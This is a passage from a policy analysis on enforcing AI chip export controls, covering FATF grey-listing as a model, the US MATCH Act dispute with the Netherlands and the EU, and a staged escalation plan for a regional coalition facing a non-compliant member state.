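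A second method in the same study, which compares flows just before and after the listing date, shows a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. This comparison could miss part of the effect because firms may pull back during the earlier evaluation. The reduction in outflows is smaller and less certain, which is a weakness in a policy against money laundering because criminals often want to move money out of a country.

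Critics object that listing burdens poorer states most. These states have fewer specialists to complete an action plan, and the loss of investment affects businesses that had no part in the regulator's failures. In early 2024, 12 of the 21 countries on the grey list were in Africa. The FATF has since changed its criteria to focus on richer countries and those with larger financial sectors, and it gives the least developed countries more time before listing them.

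A compute coalition could copy the FATF's reviews more easily than its lists. Inspectors from two members could spend a week each year with every national regulator, reading case files and accompanying staff on a visit. Publishing the grades from these reviews might also influence lenders, who are already cautious about Malaysian data centres. But the FATF's lists carry more weight because many banks must by law check customers from high-risk countries more carefully. A poor grade for chip inspections would have no comparable effect unless exporting governments or lenders agreed to use it.

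### Pressure on the Netherlands

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill before the US Congress, would give allied countries 150 days to match US restrictions on selling chipmaking machines to China. If they did not, the US government would apply its own rules to allied machines built with American technology, according to FDD Action's endorsement of the bill, *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH)* (2026). A March draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), would also have officials identify allies that had not adopted the controls and assess incentives for them to do so.

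Supporters of common controls say that US companies have given up sales without stopping China from buying the same kind of equipment elsewhere. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) says that China has imported hundreds of advanced lithography machines from the Netherlands and needs their maker, ASML, to service them constantly. The argument is reasonable, because if Dutch and Japanese companies can replace American suppliers, American companies lose sales under US-only controls that do little for security.

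The Dutch government replies that it must decide its own export controls. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported it at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that the EU's own controls had "no leakage".

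The two sides mean different things by a "gap". Šefčovič was defending how well EU states enforce their existing rules, while the bill's supporters want stricter rules. Toshiba broke a rule that Japan had accepted, but a Dutch sale that complies with Dutch law breaks no common rule. A coalition should separate disputes about enforcement from disputes about the rules themselves. If State B follows a weak rule that everyone agreed to, the others should renegotiate the rule instead of accusing State B of not enforcing it.

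In *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, Reiners (2026) writes that China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's annual revenue, and that the bill would in effect stop the company from selling new machines there or servicing existing ones. He warns that China could retaliate against Europe and that American pressure could strengthen anti-US politicians in Europe. He also expects the White House to have discretion over how strictly it applies the law, so the Dutch could make costly changes and still not know what Washington would do next.

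On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the bill might be delayed. A day later, Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), an AI-written summary of press reports, said that negotiators had included the bill in the annual US defence bill, which still needed final votes.

### Does outside pressure help regional enforcement?

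Outside pressure can make a reluctant government act. Japan passed its new law 130 days after the Toshiba story became public, soon enough to have met the MATCH Act's deadline. Malaysia took a firmer line on Speedmatrix after the US rule of November 2026.

Quick action by one government does not build a regional system. If each state answers to the US government separately, its officials have little reason to share evidence with neighbours or accept their inspectors. They may also wait for the next US request before opening a case. The coalition would then do little except pass information to the US government.

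A state has more reason to improve enforcement if it is given a deadline and gets relief from the penalty when it acts. If the penalty continues after reform, governments learn that cooperation gains them little, as the Reagan administration warned in 1987. The exporting government could support the coalition by giving it a fixed period to deal with State B and intervening only if that failed. It would probably insist on an exception for urgent threats, and on seeing enough of the evidence to know that the coalition was not simply delaying.

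### What the coalition could do about State B

Once inspectors have sealed the hidden chips, the regional body could increase pressure on State B in stages. The timings below are illustrative and count days from the first formal request.

| Step | Begins | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | Day 1 | The regional body lends two investigators and pays for them | Regional body |
| Deadline | Day 60 | State B has 60 days to open the case and secure the operator's assets | Regional body |
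| Joint supervision | Day 120 | Regional officials work inside State B's regulator and approve its major decisions | Two of States A, C and D |
| Loss of trade benefits | Day 210 | The exporting government holds back the next batch of 10,000 chips | Two of States A, C and D, with the exporter's agreement |
| Suspension | Day 365 | State B loses its votes and its access to shared benefits | Two of States A, C and D |

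State B should be able to present evidence and speak before each vote, but not vote on its own case. Requiring the other three to agree unanimously would give any one of them a veto. The EU's procedure for suspending a member's voting rights has this weakness. All the other governments must first agree that the member has seriously and persistently breached the EU's basic values, and for years Poland and Hungary each promised to protect the other. If State C faced a related case, it should not vote on State B's case either, and States A and D would both have to agree.

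Under majority voting, States A and D could use a minor failure by State B to weaken a competitor for data centre investment. State B should therefore have the right to appeal to an independent panel, which could rule within 60 days. Joint supervision would continue during the appeal so that State B's government could not use the appeal to gain time. If the evidence looked weak, the panel could put any suspension or loss of trade benefits on hold.

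The steps should also depend on why the state is not enforcing the rules. A regulator that lacks staff could keep the help for a year or more, as long as it met agreed targets, such as opening the case within 30 days and visiting every large site within six months. If a regulator had enough staff but enforced the rules against every operator except the largest, the coalition could move to joint supervision as soon as the deadline passed. If State B broke the seals or barred inspectors, the members could vote on trade benefits immediately.

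Joint supervision is probably the most useful step when a state lacks the will to enforce the rules, because it makes inaction harder without punishing anyone else. If a regional official must approve closing a case, the official can refuse when the file contains unexplained serial numbers. State B would have to give the official the necessary powers in national law when it joined, since it would be unlikely to do so during a dispute.

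Withholding chips would also hurt companies that had obeyed the rules. If each new chip earns €3,000 a year, withholding 10,000 for three months would cost their buyers €7.5 million. Even a full year's delay would cost only €30 million, a quarter of the operator's fine, so a government determined to protect the operator might accept the delay. The coalition could exempt companies whose sites had passed an inspection. This would put less pressure on the government, but it would give those companies a reason to welcome inspectors.

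State B should still have to admit inspectors while it is suspended. Otherwise, a government that wanted to avoid inspections would have a reason to get itself suspended, and half of the region's 20 large sites are in State B. The treaty could require members to give a year's notice before leaving. The exporting government could also make inspections a condition of its chip licences, so that chips delivered while State B was a member would remain open to inspection after it left.
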